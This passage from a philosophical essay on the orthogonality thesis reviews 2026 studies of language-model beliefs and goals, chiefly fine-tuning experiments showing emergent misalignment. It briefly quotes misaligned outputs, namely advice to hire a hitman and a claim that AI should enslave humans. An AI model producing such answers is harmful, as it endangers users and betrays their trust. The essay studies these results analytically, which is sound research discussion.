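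In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict how a model would answer different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and social science experiments. They asked 16 questions about each case, some calling for a probability and others for a decision.

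Several questions specified the stakes. For example, a bet might win 2 points if an event occurred and lose 1 point if it didn't, which made it worth taking at any probability above one third. Raising the prize to 19 points lowered that threshold to 5 per cent. For the most capable models, Smolin and Wilder could infer a degree of belief from some answers and use it to predict the others well. The strongest model they examined in detail also changed its decisions roughly as the stakes required. Weaker models often responded to the wording, and tended to be more cautious when a question described the same decision as a bet.

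As in the sluice case, one belief leads to different choices when the values change, but here the researchers supplied the values. A model that follows instructions about how bad a mistake is resembles the woman who makes titanium cubes for money, because its skill can serve someone else's goal. This supports Armstrong's idea of planning ability that works for many goals, but it doesn't show which goals, if any, the model has of its own.

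Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), reach a similarly divided conclusion. They argue that language models do represent the world, citing, among other examples, a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But to have desires, a model would also need stable dispositions to act, such that the best explanation of its behaviour is that it is promoting some goal. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence that language models have such dispositions suggestive but inconclusive.

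The case for desires is stronger for language agents, programs that combine a language model with files recording observations, plans and goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe one that had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories such an agent has beliefs and desires, since a sentence in its files guides its behaviour much as a desire would.

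A programmer could replace that sentence with another goal and leave the recorded observations unchanged, so the belief and the desire are about as separable as they could be. But the language model that reads the files also has tendencies from its training, and changing the sentence would not remove them.

### What training tends to produce

Even if nearly every combination of intelligence and goals is possible, some may be much easier to produce than others. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about logical possibility and doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine any goal we like. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any method of building AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

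*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes advocates of the orthogonality thesis for treating the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible as if it showed that one is likely. It also objects that Armstrong argues only against a very strong rival view, on which *every* superintelligence that people design would end up with one of a small set of goals. The second objection is fair, because even if that view is false, most superintelligences that people design could still end up with one of those goals.

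In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models, because they learn from human writing and so absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also argues that any intelligence needs such values, because without them it would face more possibilities than any computer could examine and couldn't tell which were relevant.

The first point is a good reason to expect today's models to resemble us in some ways, but it concerns how people happen to build them. The second is less persuasive. A machine needs some way to ignore irrelevant possibilities, but what is relevant depends on its goal. If the goal is to make paperclips, steel prices are relevant. The machine could also know what people find relevant without caring about the same things.

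Fine-tuning experiments, in which researchers train a finished model further, offer more direct evidence. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to programming, whereas the original model gave none. These answers included advice to hire a hitman, given to a user who was tired of her husband, and the claim that AI should enslave humans.

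The code alone was not enough to cause this. The same code did not have a similar effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to express.

Training a model on one task can change its tendencies in many others, so trainers can't count on adjusting them one at a time. This is a safer conclusion than that the training gave the model a new goal, such as harming people. The researchers call the behaviour "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed", and the model doesn't seem to try one route after another towards any particular result.

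Later studies suggest why the effect occurs and how far it extends. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a pattern of internal activity that is associated with a kind of character and was present before fine-tuning. When the researchers blocked this pattern throughout training, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the shift varies across questions, and that they could partly predict it from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, report that training on documents written by people does not reliably produce emergent misalignment, although training on artificial questions and answers based on the same documents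 does.

We would expect these results if human writing had taught the models that certain traits go together. They support Heylighen's claim that models absorb values from text, though some of those values are bad. They don't count against orthogonality. The blocking experiment slightly favours it, because researchers were able to break the link between the narrow training and the broad change.

The experiment most relevant to Hume concerns a model's beliefs about its own training. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent with slightly wrong training answers to over 60 per cent with the most wrong ones.

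They then taught the model single false facts about recent events in two ways. One set of training answers only asserted the falsehood. The other described a whole world in which it was true, which made the model believe it more deeply. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first method, misalignment correlated strongly with how much the model still believed the truth after training.

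If these internal measurements track beliefs, a belief can affect which dispositions a model ends up with. If those dispositions include anything like desires, this casts some doubt on the premise that no belief produces or destroys an intrinsic desire. But the two sets of answers also differed in wording, so belief may not explain the whole difference.

It also does not show that the model *reasoned* from a belief to a new aim. Training changed the model, and the model's beliefs influenced how it changed. This is closer to how a person might become cynical after years in a job that required her to lie. To show that an intelligent machine would come to care about people, a rationalist needs a machine that has no such concern, concludes that it ought to help them, and begins to want to because of that conclusion.
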